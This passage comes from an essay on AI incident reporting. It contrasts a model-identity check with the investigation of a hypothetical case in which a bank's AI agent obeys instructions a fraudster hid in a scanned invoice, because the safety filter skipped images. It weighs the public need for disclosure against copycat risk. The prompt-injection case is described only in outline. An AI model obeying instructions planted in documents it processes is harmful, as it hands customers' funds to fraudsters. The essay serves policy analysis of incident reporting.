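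The bank's regulator then asks why it happened. An investigator reads the records and finds that the fraudster had hidden instructions in a scanned invoice. The agent obeyed them because its developer, to save time, had not made the safety filter read scanned images. This explanation exposes a customer's invoice, a gap in the filter and an embarrassing decision by the developer. Other banks that use the agent need to know about the attack to defend themselves, but any fraudster who reads the same description can copy the attack.

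Some official reports will inherently have this problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as "serious incidents".

| | Confirming a model's identity | Explaining the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed in advance: do the two models match? | Takes shape as the investigator reads the records |
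| Useful answer | Yes or no | An account of the cause |
| Who could misuse the answer | Hardly anyone | Other fraudsters |
| What an honest owner would rather hide | Almost nothing | The gap in the filter and the decision behind it |
| What the tools can do | Nearly the whole job | Prove that nobody altered the records, hide customers' names and limit who reads them |

The identity check meets two conditions that the incident does not. Both sides can write down the question and every possible answer before anyone looks at the secret, and an honest owner loses nothing by releasing the true answer. With the incident, someone has to read the evidence before anyone knows the right question, and even an honest owner has good reason to keep part of the answer private.
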